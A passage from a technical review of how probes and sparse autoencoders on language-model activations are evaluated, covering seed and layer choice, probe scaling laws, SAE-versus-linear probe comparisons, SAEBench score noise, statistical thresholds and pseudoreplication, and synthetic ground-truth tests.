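| Linear, mean pooling | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

Choosing the seed on the test data would have made the plain attention probe look better than the rolling one. Across ten designs, choosing on validation data reduced the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed, while choosing on test data would have reduced it by 0.021. The difference is not all luck, because the test prompts differ by design from the validation prompts, and some seeds may be better at kinds of prompt that the validation set lacks.

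Architecture mattered more than seed. With median seeds, going from the linear probe to rolling attention cut the loss by 0.037. Unequal tuning may explain some of this difference. When Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against roughly 0.95 for an earlier study's logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

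To compare designs fairly, the researchers repeatedly resampled the seeds, picked the best on validation data each time, and compared test losses. Rolling attention beat each of four baselines in more than 99% of samples. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, in only 51%. This procedure accounts for chance variation from the seeds but not from the choice of test prompts.

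The seed matters less for logistic regression because, with an L2 penalty and fixed data, training has a single best solution. The seed can still matter if it also changes the data split. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that a syntax probe on a small Gemma 4 model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with three training seeds. For attention probes, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores from three seeds instead of choosing the best one.

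### Which layer and which tokens

Probes usually work best on middle and later layers, and the exact layer often matters little. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a sweep of probes that detect false answers to financial questions in three model families. AUROC rose until about two-thirds of the way through each model, then levelled off at 0.76 to 0.79. Choosing the two-thirds layer in advance lowered AUROC by at most 0.013 compared with the best layer. Training on one set of financial questions and testing on another lowered it more, by 0.07 to 0.16.

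In the same sweep, averaging over the answer's tokens beat using the last token of the prompt. But the two probes used different text, so this does not isolate the effect of pooling. *Grounding Probes* has a cleaner comparison, for probes that detect unsupported claims in another model's response. Averaging over the response beat using its second-last token by 0.100 to 0.123 AUROC, although the probed model had processed nearly all of the response by that token.

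*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that max pooling did worse than last-token reading in every case. But it fitted the probe's direction only on last tokens and then applied it to every token, so a probe trained on all the tokens might have done better.

The best pooling method also depends on the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues trained probes mainly on short prompts and tested them on some close to a million tokens long. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because averaging dilutes a short harmful request with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The attention probe missed 88%. When switched to max pooling, that probe caught every attack but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts. Rolling attention takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed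 3% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

### How many labels a probe needs

Wu and Wei (2026) ran the largest of these sweeps in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They tested every combination of two probe designs, 20 language models, six datasets and ten training set sizes, from 32 labels to a million, with three seeds for each combination. They had to build new datasets because, on many public ones, probes either neared a perfect score with few labels, which can make every design look equally good, or were still improving when the labels ran out.

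Wu and Wei measured error as 1 − AUROC. For a probe that reads every layer and token, they found that

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels and B is a fitted constant. E(N) is the lowest error that a probe on that model can reach, and it falls as the model grows. For true and false statements in the Qwen 2.5 family, E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22) and B = 3,400. A model with 7 billion parameters then has a minimum error of about 0.10. The formula predicts an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. It is only approximate, and its worst miss on this family was 0.115.

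Which probe design is better depends on the number of labels. A simple last-token probe gets close to its minimum error with fewer labels, but a larger probe does better when there are many labels. A comparison at a single dataset size could therefore favour either one.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a problem safety teams may face, which is having many examples of normal behaviour but very few of misbehaviour. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds of negative ones raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. They trained most probes with ten seeds and set aside no validation data because they had so few positive examples. But the averages cover only the five probes with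 the highest AUROC, so selection may have affected them.

### Do SAE latents make better inputs?

If SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe on a few of them should need less data and be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, which later formed the sae-probes benchmark. They used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. For the baselines, they trained five methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and an MLP, with up to ten hyperparameter settings for each.

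They asked whether SAE probes improve a researcher's toolkit. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding an option can lower the recorded test AUROC. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. Adding the SAE probe then lowers the recorded test AUROC from 0.90 to 0.88.

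With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce (2 to 1,024 examples) or classes were unbalanced (5% to 95% positive).

Validation scores are unreliable when labels are noisy or data is shifted, so in those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average when they flipped up to half the training labels, and often did worse on eight datasets with shifted test data. In one of these datasets, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text translated into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase.

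Two of their decisions could have biased the comparison. They chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have hurt the SAE probes. They also selected SAEs based on average test scores, which would have helped the SAE probes. SAE probes also did not improve the toolkit on Llama 3.1 8B, although that check used only one SAE.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues later tested this kind of pooling on 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could pool across tokens. When the baselines also included an attention probe on raw activations, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins came from a weak baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic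 Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that other positive results may still be right, since the studies differ in their latents and classifiers as well as in pooling.

SAE latents did help with one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent was more accurate than logistic regression or a probe on 128 latents. A single latent has little room to learn label errors. But logistic regression on raw activations also helped expose the bad labels.

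### Google DeepMind's negative results

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, using 4,046 examples, and tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training). They expected SAE probes to generalize better to these datasets.

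A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar test data, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar test data, these probes scored only 0.002 AUROC lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on the new data they scored 0.048 lower. The reconstructions evidently left out information that helps a probe generalise. Explained variance might not reveal this, because a direction can matter for a task while contributing little to the total variance.

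SAEs did help Smith and colleagues prepare the data. One latent that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples included questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. After this work, they gave SAE research a lower priority, also citing other negative results, including those from Kantamneni and colleagues and from AxBench.

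Supervised probes also outperformed SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regressions to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes' average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, was 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. A small set of latents may fail to match "harmful request" because the category is vague, but vagueness cannot explain this gap. The probes did have the advantage of labels for every feature.

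## How large must a difference be before it counts?

To count, a difference between two finished SAEs must be larger than the variation in scores when the same SAE is scored again. If the comparison is between two ways of training SAEs, the difference must be larger than the variation in scores between training runs that use the same method.

Scores also vary between checkpoints, the copies of an SAE saved at intervals during one training run, so a result depends partly on when training stops. Chanin's audit of SAEBench measured all three kinds of variation and found that some popular scores can barely distinguish similar SAEs, although part of its analysis counts checkpoints from the same run as separate runs.

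### Rescoring the same SAE

Chanin rescored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, with a new evaluation seed each time. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and is for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation (s) | s as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
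| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

TPP's percentage is so high partly because its mean is close to zero. The RAVEL cause score varied almost twice as much in absolute terms. But a TPP gap would still have to be larger than the score itself to be reliable.

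The sae-probes score varies less than the ordinary sparse-probing score, mainly because it averages over 113 datasets instead of five. If errors on different datasets were independent, the larger number of datasets alone would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √(113/5) ≈ 4.8, from 0.009 to about 0.002.

RAVEL disentanglement is steady for a different reason. It is the average of the cause and isolation scores, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value was 0.001. So when rescoring raised one score, it must have lowered the other by nearly the same amount. The seed seems to change the balance between editing the targeted fact and leaving other facts alone, with little effect on the total.

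Some of the noise in autointerp scores comes from SAEBench sampling 1,000 latents at random each time. When Chanin used the same 1,000 in every rescoring of one SAE, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. It fell little or not at all on three other SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

The steadiest scores varied by about the same amount on all four SAEs, but some others varied much more on one SAE than on another. SCR with 500 latents zeroed varied by 2.8% on the Llama SAE and 27% on the GPT-2 SAE, so a threshold from one SAE is only a rough guide to another.

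### The threshold for two scores

Suppose someone scores SAE A and SAE B once each. Each score has a variance of s², and the variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2s² and a standard deviation of s√2.

If s were known exactly, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 1.96 × s√2 ≈ 2.77s only 5% of the time. But Chanin estimated s from five scores, and five scores leave a lot of uncertainty. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The t distribution allows for this. With five scores there are four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776:

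threshold = 2.776 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

Averaging several rescorings of each SAE lowers the threshold. With S rescorings each, the variance of the difference is 2s²/S, and Chanin's formula becomes

threshold = t × s√(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For averages of three and five, this gives:

- S = 3: 2.776 × √(2/3) × s ≈ 2.27s
- S = 5: 2.306 × √(2/5) × s ≈ 1.46s

Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s for these two cases, which match the formula with the √2 left out (2.776/√3 ≈ 1.60 and 2.306/√5 ≈ 1.03). The correct thresholds are about 40% higher. The correct threshold for the second case, 1.46s, assumes that the user recalculates s from the ten new scores. Someone who keeps the published s has only four degrees of freedom and needs a difference of 1.76s.

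Averaging changes the conclusion about the two Gemma Scope SAEs compared earlier. On sparse probing with one latent, the SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.756 and the one with 65,000 scored 0.722, a gap of 0.034. If these were single scores, the gap would fall just short of the 0.035 threshold. But each is an average of five scores, which lowers the threshold to about 0.013 (or 0.016 with the stricter multiplier), so the gap is clearly real.

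The difference between those two SAEs is real, but it doesn't show that widening an SAE lowers its sparse-probing score, because there was only one training run at each width, and the two runs used different amounts of data.

### When the scoring procedures differ

The threshold also applies only if both SAEs were scored the same way. Papers that use autointerp differ in the text they use, the language model that writes the descriptions, and many other details.

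In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four such choices: the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. They used four autointerp methods on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open language model. In every case, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did. For one method on Pythia, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation and architecture for less than 7%.

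These percentages describe the scores of individual latents, so they don't rule out comparisons between architectures. A comparison between SAEs averages over hundreds of latents, which removes much of the noise. On Pythia, the average score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora for the method closest to SAEBench's, in which a model judges whether whole passages activate the latent. The average ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 for the method that predicts a latent's value on each token.

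A shift of 0.033 is about twice the 0.016 threshold for autointerp, although the two scores use different scales. Within one study, a change of corpus may move all the SAEs' averages together without changing their ranking, but a gap of a few hundredths between two papers that used different corpora means very little.

Autointerp is less reliable for selecting individual latents. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages from the same corpus, the new top ten for three of the four methods overlapped with the old one about as much as two random sets would. Rewording the description changed the top ten much less, and for two of the methods the overlap was still more than 40 times what would be expected by chance. The noise therefore comes mainly from which passages the test includes, so scoring each latent on several draws should reduce it.

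### Two SAEs are not two designs

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed that researchers can easily mistake a real difference between two trained networks for a difference between designs. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, such as finding names in news stories, they trained 100,000 copies of one network that differed only in their random numbers. They then split the copies into two groups, treated the groups as rival designs, and applied a standard significance test to pairs of copies.

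The designs were identical, so a sound test of designs would have found a significant difference in about 5% of pairs. The test found differences in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. For English names, a gap of about 0.42 points was enough to be significant, but 5% of pairs differed by more than 0.83 points. Picking the best of 50 copies on validation data before comparing lowered the false-alarm rates only to between 9% and 29%.

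The significance test correctly checked whether one trained network would beat another on more text of the same kind, and often one would. The mistake is to attribute that difference to the design when the random numbers used in training caused it. Chanin's 3.93s threshold doesn't prevent this mistake either, because s measures only how much the score of an already trained SAE varies.

More rescoring cannot fix this. Suppose a design's scores have a standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs and 0.004 between rescorings.

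| What the researcher does | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|
| Trains once, scores once | √(0.010² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.0108 |
| Trains once, scores 100 times | √(0.010² + 0.004²/100) ≈ 0.0100 |
| Trains three times, scores each run once | 0.0108/√3 ≈ 0.0062 |

A hundred rescorings remove almost all the scoring noise and barely improve the result. Two more training runs cut the uncertainty by over 40%.

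Chanin's formula works for comparing designs if s is the standard deviation between training runs and S is the number of runs of each design. The averages must then differ by 2.27s with three runs of each design, or by about 0.94s with ten. SAEBench appears to have only one run per variant, so it provides no estimate of s.

### Movement between checkpoints

Saving more checkpoints requires no extra training, so researchers may want to use them instead of more runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined how far checkpoints can replace runs for language models. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in the order of the data, and tested them throughout training.

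On one set of science questions, accuracy stayed within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints also tended to be noisy between seeds. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use checkpoint noise to estimate, with little compute, how noisy a benchmark is.

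They tested how often two small models trained on different data ranked in the same order as the corresponding pair of billion-parameter models. Averaging the last few checkpoints also raised agreement, from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average. They point out that this reduces only one source of noise. If a lucky seed has put a run above the average for its design, all its late checkpoints will probably be above that average too, so averaging them won't remove the seed's effect.

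Chanin compared four quite different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with L0s of 50 and 100. For each score, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by how much the score varied around its trend across checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and only 1.8 for autointerp. It was 0.7 for RAVEL isolation, which means that score varied more between checkpoints of one SAE than between the SAEs.

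A low ratio is a good reason not to trust a ranking based on one checkpoint. A high ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the four SAEs was trained with only one seed, so the spread between them could include seed effects. Chanin expects the differences between such dissimilar SAEs to be larger than any seed effects.

### Four variants and three seeds

To separate design from seed, Chanin turned to the four Matryoshka variants described earlier, which sample from one to four smaller dictionaries at each training step. With three seeds per variant and nine checkpoints per run, every score has 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 values. Write x for a single value, v for the variant, s for the training seed and t for the checkpoint. He then calculated three variances:

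V_variant = Var_v( mean of x over s and t )

V_seed = mean over v of Var_s( mean of x over t )

V_checkpoint = mean over v and s of Var_t( x )

V_variant measures the spread among the four variants' averages, V_seed the spread among runs of the same variant, and V_checkpoint the spread of scores within one run. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its share of the total variance.

Even noise gives V_variant some share, so Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of random numbers to measure it. Fewer than one in a thousand panels had a share above 0.20, and he treats a share that large as reliable evidence that a score can tell the variants apart. Seven of 34 scores passed this threshold: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, the fraction of latents that are ever active, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement. The first three all measure how closely the reconstruction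 matches the activation, so they provide much less than three separate pieces of evidence.

He also checked which variant came out best on each seed. On nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents zeroed and sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for every seed. If someone had trained each variant only once, the winner on these scores would have depended on the seed.

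On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds had a different winner, which, as Chanin notes, is about what guessing would produce. If each seed's winner were chosen at random from the four variants, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 0.375, or on about 13 scores. Another nine scores had the same winner on all three seeds, which is more informative because guessing would produce only about two.

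The variance shares also suggest that checkpoint noise is a poor substitute for seed noise in SAE scores, even if it works for language models. For SCR with 20 latents zeroed, seeds account for 68% of the variance and checkpoints for 17%. For TPP with 100 latents zeroed, the figures are 8% and 89%. Looking only at checkpoints would therefore make the SCR score seem much more reliable than it is.

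### Counting runs instead of checkpoints

The simulation behind the 0.20 cut-off is the weak point in this analysis because it drew all 108 values independently, even though nine checkpoints from one run share the same seed, initial weights and training history.

Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating related measurements as independent. In *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of six mice, three on each of two treatments, with three tissue samples taken from each mouse. The sample size is six, not 18, because the researcher assigned treatments to mice and not to samples. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) also counts measurements correlated in time, a description that fits checkpoints well. He found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature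 Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* explains that repeated measurements of one subject resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the random error look too small and the treatment effect too large.

In Chanin's panel, the training run corresponds to the mouse. He assigned a variant to each run, so there are 12 independent units. If a score never changed between checkpoints and the four variants were equally good, seed noise alone would give V_variant a share of around 0.25, and the useless score would pass the 0.20 cut-off more than half the time.

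A standard analysis of variance on the 12 runs avoids this. If the variants are equally good, each variant's average is a mean of three runs and varies a third as much as a single run does. Multiplying V_variant by three puts it on the same scale as V_seed:

F = 3 × V_variant / V_seed

F should be close to 1 if the variants do not differ. The numerator has 4 − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom and the denominator has 4 × (3 − 1) = 8. For these degrees of freedom, NIST's *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution* gives 4.07 as the value that F exceeds by chance 5% of the time.

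Chanin did not report this test, so the F values below are calculated from his published shares, which he rounded to two decimals. For comparison, the last column shows F when all 108 values are treated as independent.

| Score | Variant share | Seed share | Checkpoint share | F, 12 runs | F, 108 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 | 18.7 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
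| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| SCR, 20 latents zeroed | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Level needed at 5% | | | | 4.07 | 2.7 |

Six of the seven metrics on Chanin's list pass the F threshold of 4.07. RAVEL disentanglement falls well short at 2.9, because runs of the same variant differed about as much as the variants' averages did.

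Counting every checkpoint can be badly misleading. For SCR with 20 latents zeroed, it gives an F of 6.5, which looks like strong evidence that the variants differ. Counting runs instead gives an F of 0.7, which means the variants' averages were closer together than seed noise alone would usually leave them. Chanin's cut-offs wrongly put this score in the "weak evidence" group.

The correction can also reveal consistent differences between variants when the variant share is small. TPP with 500 latents zeroed has a variant share of only 0.05 but an F of about 15. The exact F is uncertain because the seed share is rounded to 0.01, but it is at least 9. Nearly all the variance is between checkpoints, and the different runs seem to have moved together, so their averages are still easy to tell apart. This score falls as training continues, so a score can separate variants consistently and still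 be a bad measure of quality.

By the same calculation, KL divergence (how far the SAE's reconstruction shifts the model's predictions) and TPP with two latents zeroed also pass. Autointerp may or may not pass, because rounding means its F could be anywhere between 4.0 and 4.7.

Passing shows that the four variants are not all the same, but not which is best. On sae-probes at k = 1, the best variant for one of the three seeds differed from the best for the other two. The winner can also depend on the score, even when it is the same for every seed. Sampling one smaller dictionary always gave the best squared error, while sampling two always gave the best result on sae-probes at k = 5.

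Failing the test doesn't prove that the variants are equal either, because three runs per variant can reveal only large differences. Chanin used the same three seeds for every variant, so comparing the variants within each seed may be a more sensitive test. If a seed tends to raise or lower the results of all four variants together, this comparison would remove that shared effect. The published shares don't provide enough information to do it.

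### Testing 34 scores at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. With 34 scores, we would expect about 1.7 to pass even if none of them could be used to distinguish the variants. If the scores were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁴ ≈ 83%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each score must then be significant at about the 0.15% level, which for 12 runs requires an F of roughly 14.1. The three reconstruction scores and the fraction of active latents have F values well above that. Neither version of sae-probes reaches it, and the published figures for TPP with 500 latents zeroed are rounded too coarsely to tell.

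The Bonferroni correction is probably too strict here. It limits the chance of even one false alarm, and it doesn't account for overlap between scores, such as seven versions of TPP that differ only in how many latents the evaluator zeroes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the scores that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/34, the second with 0.05 × 2/34, and so on. The last score whose p-value is below its limit passes, along with every score before it.

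With Chanin's rounded shares, eight scores pass: the three reconstruction scores, the fraction of active latents, KL divergence, TPP with 500 latents zeroed, and sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5. The highest p-value among them is about 0.008, below its limit of 0.012. Autointerp drops out, with a p-value of about 0.04.

A researcher can avoid most of this penalty by deciding in advance which score matters. Reynolds recommends naming one primary outcome before an experiment begins and treating the others as supporting information. For these 12 SAEs, sae-probes at k = 1 had an F of 10.1. That would have been convincing if a researcher had chosen this score before training, when the threshold would have been 4.07, but it falls short of the 14.1 that Bonferroni requires after a search through all 34 scores.

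## Do the scores track the right answer where it is known?

Sparse probing scores mostly track the right answer, TPP scores do not, and SCR scores do so only at some settings. Chanin tested all three by training SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, then checking whether the SAEs that recovered those features best also scored highest.

This test is needed because a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the number of latents with a positive bias would be the same every time it was counted, and might well differ between architectures, but it wouldn't measure whether the latents stand for real features.

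### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data on which he and Garriga-Alonso had compared five SAE designs. It has 16,384 features, each a direction in 768-dimensional space. To make an activation, a program picks which features are active, draws a size for each, multiplies each feature's direction by its size, and adds up the results. On average, 34 features are active at once.

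Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the features several properties that they expect real features to have. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature like "dog" can be active only when its parent, "animal", is active, and siblings like "dog" and "bird" are never active together. A few features are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together.

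The directions also overlap, because there are far more features than dimensions. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On average, a feature's closest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.15, ignoring sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about this much overlap if it stored a billion features.

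They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these data, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. They compare each SAE with the ground truth in two ways.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and MCC is the average over the M pairs:

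MCC = (1/M) Σ |cosine similarity of latent and paired feature|

Three latents with similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35 would have an MCC of 0.70.

F1 compares when a feature and its latent are active. Suppose "animal" is active on 100 activations and its latent on 120, and both are active on 80 of the same ones. Precision is 80/120 ≈ 0.67, recall is 80/100 = 0.80, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.73. The reported score is the average F1 over all latents.

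F1 and MCC can favour different SAEs. Raising L0 makes latents active more often, which improves recall but lowers precision. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily in four of the five designs, while MCC rose slightly or levelled off.

### Scoring 35 SAEs against the truth

Chanin trained the five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0s each, then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. For sparse probing, he wrote 92 tasks, each of which is to detect whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. The combinations imitate concepts like "the letter L", which a model might store as separate features for the capital and the lower-case letter. For TPP he used groups of four sibling features, and for SCR he used pairs of features from different trees. He could not test autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL,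 which needs a language model to intervene on.

The table gives the rank correlation of each score with MCC and with F1 across the 35 SAEs. If a score were unrelated to the truth, its correlation would still typically differ from zero by about 0.17 by chance.

| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
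| Sparse probing, single features | k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 latents zeroed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 latents zeroed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

These correlations pool all seven L0s, so L0 could confound them. A score that simply rose with L0 would tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does with 500 latents zeroed. Sparse probing on combinations correlates positively with both, so L0 alone is unlikely to explain its result.

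Sparse probing has a different weakness. It can identify a bad SAE but is less useful for ranking good ones, because their accuracies are all close to the maximum. On single features with k = 16, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

With ten latents zeroed, the usual setting, TPP's ranking was unrelated to MCC. It did worse on a control that used only rare features (those outside the 4,096 most common), which Chanin assumed the SAEs had no room to learn. TPP should not have correlated with MCC there, but the correlation was 0.42, higher than for the features the SAEs were supposed to have learned.

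SCR's correlation of 0.65 at the same setting looks acceptable, but a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin gave this dictionary 4,096 true features as its directions and their exact values as its latents. When 50 or more latents were zeroed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary keeps each feature in a single latent, so zeroing a fixed number of latents may also remove information the classifier needs.

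Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the data, and SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because each version had only five trained SAEs. With so few, a correlation is typically 0.5 away from zero by chance.

Evidence from real SAEs also counts against both scores. In the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50 that Chanin trained on Gemma 2 2B, SCR with ten latents zeroed fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens after the initial warm-up. That is three times the smallest reliable gap of 0.031 he had found for this score on another SAE. TPP rose slightly in all four SAEs when ten latents were zeroed, but fell in all four when 50 or more were. If these declines showed that the SAEs were getting worse, researchers should stop training early.

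That argument assumes that more training makes an SAE better. But training lowers the loss, and when L0 is too low, the dictionary with the lowest loss is wrong.

### Why a low L0 mixes features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrates this with two features, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has size 1 when active. The first is active alone on 40% of activations, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. On average, 1.2 features are active, but the SAE may use only one latent at a time.

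A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. When both features are active, the SAE has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. If the first latent is turned towards the second feature, in the direction (0.6, 0.4) scaled to length 1, it reconstructs (1, 1) as about (1.15, 0.77) when both features are active, which is nearly right. When the first feature is active alone, it reconstructs (1, 0) as about (0.69, 0.46), which is worse than before.

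| Active features | Share of activations | Error, separate latents | Error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.400 | 0.154 |

Mixing the features cuts the average error by more than half. The SAE could reach zero error by keeping the first latent at (1, 0) and pointing the second halfway between the features, but then no latent would represent the second feature.

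Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a simplified TopK SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. If some activations have more active features than the number of latents the SAE can activate at once, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. A small change towards mixing features always reduces the error, so training would move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

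They saw this happen in an experiment with five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those four latents mixed in a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

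When the features were uncorrelated, the trained SAEs did not mix them, although the proof predicts mixing whenever features are active together. The biases probably explain the difference. A trained SAE can use its decoder bias to account for the average amount of a missing feature, which leaves only the correlated part for the latents to pick up.

The problem was worse in a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, it affected every latent in the trained SAE, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. A researcher choosing between the two from the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would reject the correct dictionary.

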